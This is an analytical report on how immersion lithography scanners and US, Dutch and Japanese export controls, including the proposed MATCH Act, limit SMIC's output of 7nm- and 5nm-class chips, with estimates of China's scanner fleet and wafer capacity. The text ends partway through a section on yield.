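# Immersion Lithography Tools and Export Controls as Limits on SMIC's Advanced Chip Production

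## Why SMIC depends on immersion scanners, and what the export rules forbid

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest contract chipmaker, meaning it manufactures chips that other firms design. Its main customer for advanced chips is Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, which designs phone processors and AI accelerators. SMIC prints these chips with immersion scanners, machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon through a film of water. It has bought almost all of its scanners from the Dutch firm ASML, which accounts for 90 percent of worldwide immersion shipments according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. Since 2022, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have restricted which scanners Chinese factories may buy and who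 may service them. SMIC's advanced output therefore depends on how many scanners it has, how well they run, and which ones it can still legally buy.

### How a scanner prints a chip

A factory builds a chip layer by layer on a wafer, a 300 mm disc of silicon. For each patterned layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a scanner shines light through a mask, a glass plate that carries the layer's pattern. A lens shrinks the image, and the scanner sweeps it across the wafer one small field at a time. Chemicals then wash away part of the film, and an etching step cuts the pattern into the material below. A 7nm-class logic chip goes through this cycle more than 80 times, by AEI's count. Most of those layers are coarse enough for an ordinary exposure, but the dozen or so finest are not.

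Engineers estimate the finest pattern a scanner can print with a short formula:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The smallest half-pitch a scanner can print in a single exposure is k₁λ/NA. The half-pitch is half the distance between neighboring lines in a regular row, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. k₁ covers everything else in the process and cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure. NA cannot exceed 1 in air, but ASML's immersion lenses reach 1.35 because water bends light more than air does. With 193 nm light, the smallest half-pitch is therefore 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm, which means one line about every 72 nm. In practice, factories space lines 76 to 80 nm apart.

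In the first 7nm process at TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that leads contract chipmaking, wires repeat every 40 nm and transistor fins every 30 nm. ("7nm" names a generation; nothing on the chip measures 7 nm.) A single immersion exposure cannot print lines that close together. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nm light and can print the 40 nm wires in one pass, but the Dutch government has blocked exports of these scanners to China since 2019, as AEI notes.

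SMIC gets around this with multipatterning, which builds one fine layer in several coarser steps. The direct method splits the layer between two masks. The factory prints and etches every second line at 80 nm spacing, coats the wafer again, and prints the missing lines in the gaps. The spacer method needs only one exposure to draw the lines. The factory prints temporary ridges 80 nm apart, coats them with a thin film, etches the film away everywhere except on the ridges' two sides, and then dissolves the ridges. Each ridge leaves two lines, so the spacing falls to 40 nm, and a second round can halve it again. Spacers only make long parallel lines, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them into circuits.

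Multiple patterning takes more scanner time because the finest layers need two, three or four exposures where EUV would need one. It also requires better overlay, the accuracy with which one printed pattern lines up with those beneath it. If lines 20 nm wide with 20 nm gaps are printed in two halves and the second half lands 3 nm off, one gap shrinks to 17 nm and its neighbour grows to 23 nm, which can short a circuit or slow it down. Each extra step can also introduce defects. For example, if 30 added steps each spoiled 1 percent of the chips, only 74 percent would survive them. AEI cites estimates that SMIC's 5nm-class process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields (the share of chips that work) as low as 20 percent. A commercial foundry with access to EUV would have no reason to accept those costs and yields, but SMIC has no such access.

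### The rules from 2020 to 2024

In December 2020 the US Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell it American goods. Licence applications for equipment needed only at 10nm and below faced a presumption of denial.

The US rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to send American equipment and parts to any Chinese factory that made advanced chips, whoever owned it. For logic chips, "advanced" meant roughly the 14nm generation and anything finer. "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents and American companies) also needed a licence to supply or service equipment at such a factory, even if the equipment was made abroad. The rule did not single out any ASML scanner, and a Dutch engineer could still repair a Dutch machine in an advanced SMIC factory if the parts were outside US jurisdiction.

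Washington wanted its allies to impose their own controls. In January 2023 the three governments reached an informal understanding to restrict lithography tools above certain performance thresholds. They never published the terms, so any provisions on buyers or servicing have to be inferred from the national rules that followed.

In July 2023, Japan began requiring a licence to export 23 more kinds of chipmaking equipment to China, including advanced immersion scanners, regardless of the buyer. This matters to SMIC mainly because Nikon, the only established maker of immersion scanners besides ASML, is Japanese. Japan did not copy the American ban on servicing.

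The Dutch government restricted exports in two steps, a year apart. The first, in force from 1 September 2023, required a licence to export the NXT:2000i and every later ASML immersion model, regardless of the buyer. It covered scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, meaning they align two layers printed on the same machine to within that distance. ASML's NXT:1980Di, rated at 1.6 nm, was not covered.

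In October 2023 the United States closed much of that margin by raising the overlay limit to 2.40 nm. The new rule extended controls to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i when they were bound for a Chinese site making advanced chips. Normally a foreign machine bound for China comes under US export law only if American content exceeds 25 percent of its value. For these scanners the rule lowered that threshold to zero, so any controlled American component brought them under US law. The 2022 ban on servicing by US persons stayed in place.

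The second Dutch step came on 7 September 2024, when the Dutch government took over export licensing of ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i from the US government. ASML described the change as technical. AEI treats the two Dutch steps as one, dating Dutch control of advanced immersion scanners to September 2024, and concludes that Chinese firms had two years to stockpile. That is wrong for the NXT:2000i and its successors, which had already needed a Dutch licence for a year, but closer to the truth for the older machines, which Chinese firms bought in quantity before each rule took effect.

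The US rule of December 2024 added 140 entities, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List. It also widened the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to foreign-made goods produced with US technology. The December rule exempted equipment exported from the Netherlands and Japan, which left the Dutch government to decide on ASML's sales. Without that exemption, it could have covered every ASML scanner. The rule also restricted software that, according to AEI, could unlock settings on older scanners that are useful for multipatterning.

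### The same machine, a different factory

ASML is not allowed to ship an NXT:1980i to the lines where SMIC makes 7nm-class chips, but it can still sell the same model to another Chinese factory. Van Gerven (2026) wrote in April, in *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*, that ASML needs a licence to ship its more advanced models to certain Chinese companies but can still serve other parts of the market. According to van Gerven, the Dutch government, unlike the American one, also continues to allow servicing and repair in China.

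There is a reasonable case for applying the controls by factory, because a 28nm plant making chips for cars or televisions also needs immersion scanners. Its finest layers are close to the limit of a single exposure. But such a plant orders the same NXT:1980i as one that plans to multipattern, so the regulator has to rely on what the buyer declares and on what it can later find out. AEI objects to this reliance and proposes controls based on what a tool can do, wherever in China it is going.

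### The MATCH Act

Two bills now before the US Congress would bar sales of immersion scanners to SMIC's older-generation factories as well as its advanced ones, because their controls on "covered facilities" reach any site that SMIC owns. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced H.R. 8170, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), on 2 April, and Senator Pete Ricketts introduced S. 4281, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), on 13 April. Both cover all immersion scanners, and the House bill specifies that this applies regardless of overlay. Both would stop sales to every factory in China except existing plants that foreign companies own and run. Both name five Chinese chip companies as warranting comprehensive controls: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, and the memory makers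 ChangXin Memory Technologies and Yangtze Memory Technologies. The House bill also lists ten Chinese equipment firms.

Allied governments would have 150 days from enactment to adopt controls with the same practical effect. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to claim jurisdiction over equipment made in their countries, either directly or because it contains American components. ASML is exposed to the second kind of claim because its light sources come from Cymer, its subsidiary in California.

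The texts differ on servicing, though all of them define it broadly to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. As introduced, both bills required a licence for such work and directed officials to deny it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee then took up a softer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). According to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, the committee approved this version, with further amendments, by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April.

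| | House and Senate bills as introduced | House committee substitute, before amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, extendable by 90 | 240 days, extendable by 60 |
| Sale of immersion scanners | Licence required, policy of denial | Licence required, presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence required, policy of denial | Licence required, no express policy of denial |
| Expiry | Five years (House); none (Senate) | Five years |

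The substitute is less clear on servicing than the table suggests. A later clause requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", directly after a clause that sets a presumption of denial for sales. A strict administration could treat this as an effective ban on servicing, while a lenient one could approve most repairs. The substitute defines the equipment by control-list numbers and doesn't mention immersion scanners, but it sets aside one of the listed parameters, apparently the overlay test, which would extend its coverage to the whole NXT:1980i family.

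The sponsors argue that the current rules have gaps and that American firms suffer as a result. Senator Pete Ricketts' office, in *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), presented the bill as a way to close "servicing and entity-specific loopholes" and to deny adversaries machines they cannot build themselves. Representative John Moolenaar, a cosponsor quoted in Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America's chip making leadership*, spoke of a level playing field for US and allied toolmakers. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) backs the bill as a way to close the "allied gap" between American restrictions and those of the Netherlands and Japan.

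The Dutch government's first objection to the bill is that export control is a matter of national sovereignty, and it lobbied against the bill on that ground in June, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state agency report that relays Politico. It also prefers to judge licences case by case and expects the bill to harm ASML and strain relations with China, IO+ reported in May in *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that Europe's existing controls do not leak.

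That last claim does not really answer the sponsors' complaint, because even if the Dutch enforce their licences perfectly, an NXT:1980i could still go lawfully to a Chinese factory outside the restricted group. The sovereignty and commercial objections also stand whether or not the controls are evaded. JPMorgan estimates that the measures would cut ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10 percent, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), and *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

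As of 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act is not law, but its supporters are trying to pass it as part of the annual defense authorization act. In July, before the Senate began debating its defense bill, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news item reposted on the senator's website, reported from unnamed sources that a planned package of changes to the bill would include the MATCH Act. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the chip measures (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the MATCH Act.

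Negotiators had not released the combined text by 4 December. According to Faisal, it keeps the 150-day deadline but softens the Senate's position on servicing by requiring ASML to get American permission to service restricted tools in China, instead of banning that work outright. Congressional leaders want a final vote before the holiday recess. If the president signed the bill in late December, the allies' deadline would fall in late May 2027.

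## Counting the scanners that SMIC could use

ASML publishes how many immersion scanners it sells worldwide each year, but not how many go to each Chinese customer. To estimate SMIC's fleet, an analyst has to take China's share of the world total, add the machines that arrived in earlier years, and then divide the result among SMIC, memory makers, factories that make older kinds of chips, and factories linked to Huawei. The data are fairly good for China as a whole but poor for any single owner.

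### Deliveries to China

ASML sold 129 immersion scanners in 2024. AEI multiplied that by a Chinese share of 70 percent and got about 90 machines, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. It took the 70 percent from a December 2025 commentary by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, but the figure had appeared two months earlier in a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee had obtained sales data from ASML and four other makers of chip equipment. Its report gives the 70 percent as a share "by unit volume", meaning machines rather than revenue.

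The committee's other figures support this. It puts China's share of ASML's "dry" scanners, the older designs that work without water, at 64 percent, and ASML sold 245 of those in 2024. Seventy percent of the 129 immersion scanners plus 64 percent of the 245 dry ones is about 247 machines, or 59 percent of the 418 lithography systems ASML sold that year. The committee reports the same percentage for all lithography.

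In 2024, China accounted for 41 percent of the value of the systems ASML sold and 36 percent of its total revenue, which includes servicing. Both figures are lower than China's share of the number of systems sold because ASML's most expensive machines, the EUV scanners, all go elsewhere. A German news article, WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026), describes the 41 percent as a share of systems delivered, but HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026) correctly calls it a share of revenue.

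The same multiplication works for earlier years, using the worldwide totals in ASML's annual reports:

| Year | Immersion scanners ASML sold worldwide | China's share of machines, per the House committee | Implied deliveries to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 81 | 26% | 21 |
| 2023 | 125 | 45% | 56 |
| 2024 | 129 | 70% | 90 |

These add up to 167 machines in three years. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says that China imported "about 180 DUV machines" between 2021 and 2024. DUV, or deep ultraviolet, normally includes dry scanners too, but China received about 247 DUV machines in 2024 alone, so the 180 must refer to immersion scanners. Subtracting the 167 would leave about 13 for 2021, which is plausible given that ASML sold 81 worldwide that year.

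Leaving out Nikon makes little difference because ASML accounts for nearly all immersion sales. AI Futures Project cites market data putting ASML's share at 98.7 percent in 2024, compared with AEI's figure of 90 percent. A bigger problem is that sales to China can include machines sold to foreign-owned plants there, such as SK hynix's memory factory in Wuxi and TSMC's factory in Nanjing, which SMIC cannot use.

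### The whole fleet

The most detailed count comes from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), which advocates a ban on all exports of immersion scanners to China. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) reported its findings in October. According to WinFuture, CTS counts 343 immersion scanners delivered since 2012, including 270 NXT:1980i, 22 NXT:2050i and six NXT:2000i machines. These three models add up to about 300 machines capable of 7nm-class work by multipatterning.

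CTS estimates that Chinese firms received about 90 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and another 89 in 2025, for more than €11.6 billion in total. ASML's published accounts are not detailed enough to confirm this, but the amounts are plausible. The total averages about €5.8 billion a year, and ASML's system sales to China in 2024 were about €8.9 billion, which leaves room for dry scanners and other equipment. If ASML made close to 130 immersion machines a year, the figure given in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, the 2025 estimate implies that China was still taking about two thirds of them.

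The CTS and AI Futures figures are compatible. Subtracting 89 machines for 2025 and 180 for 2021 to 2024 from the 343 leaves about 74 for the years before 2021, which would be the older installed base.

*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, put the number of scanners in operation at 350 in November and valued the fleet at more than $25 billion. Cumulative deliveries may be higher. If ASML delivered 40 more in 2026, for example, the total delivered would be above 380, and 350 in operation would mean that a few dozen had been retired, stored or taken apart. The estimate of 350 could also just be the CTS number rounded up.

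| Source | Number | What it covers | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEI | about 90 | Deliveries in 2024 | Estimate from company and committee data |
| AI Futures Project | about 180 | Deliveries, 2021 to 2024 | Analysts' estimate |
| CTS, reported by WinFuture | 343 | Deliveries from 2012 to the start of 2026 | Analysts' estimate |
| @lithos_graphein | 350 | In operation, November 2026 | Engineer's estimate |

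Nobody outside the industry seems to know how many of the delivered machines are running. Gerke reports in *China hortet ASML-Technik* that the stockpile would support several years of expansion, which suggests that some machines are not yet in use. Unused scanners don't add to this year's output, but they could increase production after a sales ban.

### Buying ahead of the rules

ASML's quarterly results give China's share of its system sales by value. They cover every kind of machine, so they are only a rough guide to immersion scanners, but they do show the timing:

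| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 2024 | 49% | 49% | 47% | 27% |
| 2025 | 27% | 27% | 42% | 36% |

China's share rose steeply in the months before the first Dutch licence rule took effect in September 2023. It stayed near half until the Dutch government took over licensing of the NXT:1980i in September 2024, then dropped to 27 percent. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the newer NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero. If nearly all of the 90 scanners China received in 2024 were NXT:1980i machines, and deliveries followed orders, it received a little over 30 machines of that model in 2023. The other 25 or so scanners delivered that year would have been mostly newer models, close to the 28 newer machines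 that CTS counts in the whole fleet.

The surge had other causes besides stockpiling. Some of the equipment makers told the committee that customers outside China had cut their spending in 2023, so the makers shipped backlogged Chinese orders from 2021 and 2022 instead. This would have raised China's share even if no Chinese firm had been worried about export controls. But it doesn't explain the switch between models, or why purchases stayed high through 2024 and recovered in late 2025. Chinese factories outside the restricted group could still buy the NXT:1980i throughout that period, and they had reason to expect to lose that access.

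China's share of ASML's system sales was 33 percent in 2025 and fell to about 14 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that China accounted for roughly 16 percent of ASML's net sales in the first half. ASML expected about 20 percent for the full year, which would require a share well above 20 percent in the second half. A falling share overstates the drop in the number of machines sold to China if ASML's sales to other countries are growing, as they have been with the demand for AI chips.

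Future deliveries may include another model, the NXT:1965i, an older design that ASML had discontinued. It apparently escapes the present controls because its overlay is coarser than the 2.40 nm limit. In April 2026 Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, cited press reports that ASML planned to begin shipping the scanner to China by the end of the year, and he asked the State Department to press the Dutch government over it. According to the committee's summary of his letter, House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026), he wants Chinese factories to face rules on the NXT:1965i at least as strict as those on the more capable NXT:1980i. An analyst who tracks only the NXT:1980i could miss these machines.

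### Who has the machines

SMIC bought at most $2.98 billion worth of equipment from ASML in 2024. According to sales data obtained by the House Select Committee on the CCP, that was ASML's total for the year to companies that were already "restricted" at the time, including SMIC. It was about a quarter of ASML's nearly $12 billion in Chinese revenue. The committee counts a company as restricted if it is on one of three US government lists or is a known affiliate of a company that is. Sales to these companies were not necessarily illegal, and may not even have needed a licence.

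SMIC has been on the Entity List since 2020, so all of its purchases should fall within that $2.98 billion. CTS's figures imply a price of about €65 million per scanner, or $74 million at the committee's exchange rate. Even if SMIC had been the only restricted buyer and had spent the full amount on ASML immersion scanners, it could have bought only about 40 of the 90 that reached China that year, or 53 at the bottom of AEI's price range. SMIC probably bought far fewer, because other restricted firms such as Yangtze Memory were also large customers, and factories need dry scanners too.

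This ceiling is correct only if the committee's list of affiliates is complete, and the committee doubts that such lists ever are. It links three chipmakers, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, to Huawei. They were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five equipment makers between 2022 and 2024, but the United States did not restrict them until December 2024. For four of the five equipment makers, companies restricted by February 2025 accounted for 45 percent of Chinese revenue over those three years. Partial data for early 2025 show that ASML and the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron sold less to restricted buyers than in 2024, but more than in 2022.

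Washington also approved many sales to SMIC itself. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one equipment maker applied for 196 US licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates. The Commerce Department granted 110 and refused 22. A second maker got 39 approvals out of 66 applications. The committee thinks these licences very likely did not cover advanced equipment, but a factory for older chips still needs many of the same kinds of machine.

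State-owned enterprises supplied 69 percent of the five makers' Chinese revenue in 2024. The committee treats this as a reason to control exports to the whole country, since firms with a common owner can share equipment. For example, one arm of the Shenzhen city government owns SwaySure, Pengxinxu and Pengxinwei, another factory in Huawei's network. However, common ownership is not evidence that any particular scanner has moved between firms.

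Memory makers use another part of the immersion scanner fleet for the finest layers of DRAM, the working memory in computers. ChangXin Memory was a customer of four of the five equipment makers, and a sister company that the United States had not restricted was a customer of all five. The committee does not say how many scanners either company has.

*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, provides the case for counting the fleet as a single pool. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings joined by a "wafer bridge", an overhead track that carries wafers between them. One building makes advanced chips and is on the Entity List, while the other runs older processes and can import equipment much more freely. SMIC could misuse a scanner in the second building without moving it, by sending wafers across the bridge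 for exposure and bringing them back. Patel and colleagues also point out that a buyer can take delivery at a warehouse and later install the machine elsewhere.

Their evidence shows that diversion would be easy, but not how often it happens. They found a similar arrangement in Shenzhen, where Pengjin, which was not then on the Entity List, was building across the street from Pengxinwei, which was listed. They estimated that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. More than half of this equipment came from American companies, which do not make immersion scanners, so ASML's share was at most a few billion dollars.

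If Chinese factories are interchangeable, as some argue, SMIC could use any of the roughly 300 capable scanners in the country. That is a reasonable upper limit, but I don't think it is a good estimate of how many SMIC could use in practice.

Taking scanners from memory plants and older-generation factories would reduce China's output of other chips it needs, and SMIC has no claim on machines in foreign-owned plants.

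### What SMIC's spending can and cannot show

SMIC's reported capital spending provides a cross-check. It was about $5.7 billion in 2020, $4.5 billion in 2021, $6.4 billion in 2022, $7.5 billion in 2023, $7.3 billion in 2024 and $8.1 billion in 2025. Between 2022 and 2024, SMIC's spending rose by about 15 percent, while deliveries of immersion scanners to China more than quadrupled. Unless SMIC shifted its budget heavily towards lithography, other buyers must have taken most of the increase.

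SMIC's 2024 budget of $7.3 billion is also consistent with the ceiling of 40 scanners. If SMIC spent a fifth of it on lithography, about $1.5 billion, it could have bought 20 immersion scanners if it bought no dry ones. The one-fifth share is an assumption, and SMIC could have spent well above it for a year or two if it was stockpiling scanners.

None of this shows how many scanners SMIC uses for advanced chips. Capital spending includes buildings, cleanrooms and hundreds of other machines, and SMIC has also been building several large factories for 28nm and older processes. An NXT:1980i costs the same whether it prints 28nm chips or 7nm-class ones. Payments also fall in different quarters from deliveries, and a machine can sit unused for a long time before it enters production.

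SMIC's capacity figures have the same limitation. At the end of 2025, it could process the equivalent of a little over one million 200 mm wafers a month, or roughly 450,000 wafers of 300 mm by area. That total covers every process SMIC runs, and the company reports its sales by wafer size, not by process generation.

The 2026 accounts are even harder to interpret. SMIC reported capital spending of $1.84 billion in the second quarter and $1.09 billion in the third. In the same quarters it paid $0.96 billion and $1.31 billion into associates, which are companies it influences but does not control. SMIC does not name them in its results, so some may be building chip factories, or they may have nothing to do with lithography. If an associate used the money to buy immersion scanners, the purchase would not appear in SMIC's capital spending.

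## Turning scanners into 7nm-class and 5nm-class wafers

The number of wafers a fleet of scanners can print follows from a short formula:

wafers per year = scanners × wafers per hour × 8,760 × share of time productively used ÷ immersion exposures per wafer

A year has 8,760 hours. "Wafers per hour" counts passes through the machine, so a wafer that needs 40 immersion exposures is counted 40 times. The calculated output is an upper limit because a factory also needs enough of every other kind of machine and scraps some of the wafers it starts.

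### Speed and productive time

ASML (2015) rated the NXT:1980Di at 275 wafers an hour at launch. ASML's product page for a later version, *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, lists 330. Actual speed depends on the dose of light the light-sensitive film needs, because a higher dose requires a slower sweep. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in the SemiAnalysis article *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, considered 330 a bit optimistic. They assumed that SMIC uses twice ASML's dose and estimated about 165 wafers an hour.

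A scanner that exposed 275 wafers an hour without stopping would make 2.4 million exposures a year, the ceiling AEI uses. Real scanners stop for maintenance and wait for wafers, masks and test results. Chinese factories don't publish their average output, but some records exist from elsewhere. ASML (2010) reports that by the end of 2010, more than 25 immersion scanners had each processed over a million wafers within a year. eTesters' *Immersion Systems*, which reproduces undated ASML text, says newer machines have exceeded 6,000 wafers a day, or 91 percent of the ceiling for a machine rated at 275 an hour.

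Those figures are for the best machines on their best days, and data on EUV scanners show how much lower output can be over a full year. In ASML slides posted by EUV Litho (2023), the daily record for a machine rated at 160 wafers an hour is just over 3,000 wafers, or 78 percent of its ceiling. According to the slides, 51 EUV machines each exposed more than half a million wafers in 2022. Half a million is 36 percent of that model's annual ceiling.

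Half the ceiling is a reasonable working value that allows for both stoppages and slow exposures. At that rate, an NXT:1980Di makes 1.2 million exposures a year, or about 100,000 a month, so a factory producing 100,000 wafers a month needs about as many of these scanners as each wafer has immersion exposures.

### Exposures per wafer

AEI's figure of more than 80 lithography steps comes from *7nm Fab Challenges*, a 2016 trade article in Semiconductor Engineering. In it, Samuel Wang, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said 7nm logic could take more than 80 "photo passes", compared with 50 for 28nm. That count includes passes through the dry scanners that print the coarser layers, so using 80 for immersion exposures alone is deliberately pessimistic.

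ASML's count is lower. Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Lithography Choices* quotes the company as saying that 7nm takes 34 lithography steps with immersion multipatterning and nine with EUV. ASML must have been counting only the finest layers, since no logic chip has just nine layers in total. It was also promoting EUV at the time, so it had a reason to exaggerate the difference.

The estimate closest to SMIC's own process is from Patel and colleagues, who in 2023 estimated more than 60 lithography layers, about 40 of them critical. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites a comparison that found 19 spacer-patterned masks in an immersion-only 7nm process, but that comparison only counts masks up to the second layer of wiring. The teardown firm TechInsights sells subscribers a full count for SMIC's newest process as part of its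 *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*.

The table gives the number of scanners needed at 275 wafers an hour and half the ceiling:

| Immersion exposures per wafer | 20,000 wafers a month | 100,000 wafers a month | 500,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 (ASML's count) | 7 | 34 | 170 |
| 40 (SemiAnalysis's critical layers) | 8 | 40 | 200 |
| 80 (every pass, dry ones included) | 16 | 80 | 400 |

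Equipment costs also suggest that the true number is nearer 40 than 80. Wang estimated that a 7nm factory needs $160 million of equipment for every 1,000 wafers a month, so equipment for 100,000 a month would cost $16 billion. At about $74 million each, 40 immersion scanners would take up 19 percent of that, and 80 would take up 37 percent. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that lithography makes up nearly 25 percent of the world's spending on chipmaking equipment, a share that also includes dry scanners.

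### AEI's estimate

AEI estimates that the 90 or so immersion scanners China bought in 2024 "could sustain several million 7 nm–class wafer starts". At the ceiling of 2.4 million exposures each, 90 scanners make about 217 million exposures a year. At AEI's figure of 80 exposures per wafer, that is enough for 2.7 million wafers, but only if the scanners never stop. At half the ceiling, they could process 1.4 million wafers, or 2.7 million if each wafer needed only 40 exposures. AEI's estimate could therefore still hold with realistic running time if wafers need fewer exposures than it assumed.

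The bigger problem is that AEI's estimate depends on all 90 machines making advanced logic, but SMIC bought at most about 40 of them. If SMIC used 20 of the 2024 machines for 7nm-class chips, it could print about 50,000 wafers a month at 40 exposures per wafer. That is far below AEI's total but still more than twice what all of China reportedly makes.

### Why reported output is so much lower

China produced fewer than 20,000 wafers of its most advanced chips in early 2026 and aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years, according to Nikkei's unnamed sources. Some said Beijing also wanted another 500,000 by 2030. TrendForce's summary of the Nikkei report, *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), does not say whether these figures are monthly, but they almost certainly are. Patel and colleagues' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (2024) had already reported that SMIC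 had run tens of thousands of wafers for Huawei's Ascend AI chips alone. A national total below 20,000 a year would hardly cover those, let alone the wafers for Huawei's phones.

The figures cover all of China, including SMIC, Hua Hong and several factories linked to Huawei. The industry association SEMI projected world capacity for 7nm and finer processes at 1.16 million wafers a month in 2026. China's reported output is less than 2 percent of that.

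If all of the roughly 300 capable scanners in China made 7nm-class logic, they could print about 750,000 wafers a month at 40 exposures per wafer, or 375,000 at 80. Weak demand doesn't explain why actual output is lower. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes a shortage of manufacturing capacity that is more pressing than any shortage of designs.

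Most of the gap is probably due to allocation. In 2023 Patel and colleagues had heard that SMIC's first 7nm factory would have 15 immersion scanners installed by mid-2024. They calculated that it could make 30,000 wafers a month, assuming 165 exposures an hour, 60 layers per wafer and no stoppages. If the scanners were productive 80 percent of the time, the factory could make 24,000 a month, which is not far above Nikkei's figure for the whole country. SMIC may have added advanced lines since then, but the reported output doesn't require many more than 15 scanners.

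The other scanners are already in use. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reported that SMIC ran at 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* argued in January 2023 that SMIC could make well over 100,000 7nm wafers a month by reassigning its hundred-plus DUV machines. But that count included dry scanners, and later that year SemiAnalysis had heard of "well over 30" advanced immersion machines at SMIC. At 40 exposures per wafer, SMIC would have needed about 40 immersion scanners to make 100,000 wafers a month, so it would have had to give up nearly all its other production on those machines.

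Memory makers' demand for the machines is also growing. Tom's Hardware reports a projection that ChangXin Memory will start about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 40,000 in 2020. Assuming each wafer takes 20 immersion exposures, that output would occupy 70 scanners.

A new production line also takes a long time to ramp up. A factory typically needs 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, which projected 80 to 85 layers at 7nm. At that rate, a wafer would spend roughly three to four months in the factory. Engineers who change an early step may wait that long to find out whether more of the finished chips work.

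There is less evidence that shortages of other equipment are holding SMIC back. In 2023 Patel and colleagues found that foreign suppliers were selling China almost every tool they offered, because most etching, deposition and inspection machines for 7nm can plausibly serve a 28nm line. The rules have tightened since, and AI Futures Project lists controls on advanced deposition, etching and measurement tools. Multipatterning makes these controls more effective, because every spacer step needs extra deposition and etching, and each added layer needs measuring. But Chinese toolmakers have sold many of their own etching, deposition and cleaning machines as replacements.

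Two things used with the scanner are harder to replace: the coater track and photoresist, the light-sensitive film that the track spreads on the wafer. The track also bakes the film and develops the pattern after exposure. Tokyo Electron had 89 percent of the world market for tracks in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware, while the Chinese maker Kingsemi had reached only the 28nm class. Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for the kind of photoresist that immersion scanners use. Neither dependence has so far stopped SMIC from making 7nm-class chips, but a much larger output would need many more tracks and much more photoresist.

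Going from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a month would also require about $13 billion of equipment by Wang's 2016 estimate, and adding a further 500,000 would require $80 billion. SMIC's total capital spending in 2025 was $8.1 billion. Reaching the full target of 600,000 a month would also take about 240 immersion scanners if each wafer needs 40 exposures, or 480 if each needs 80. Even 240 would be most of the capable scanners already in China.

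Ahmad and Wagner (2026) write in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, another SemiAnalysis article, that SMIC is licensing its two newest processes to Hua Hong on government orders. Hua Hong could then make advanced chips with the scanners already in its own factories, which would raise China's output of these chips but not SMIC's.

### From wafers to working chips

A wafer is only worth as much as the working chips on it. If defects fall at random and any one of them ruins a chip, the share that works is:

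yield = e^(−defect density × chip area)

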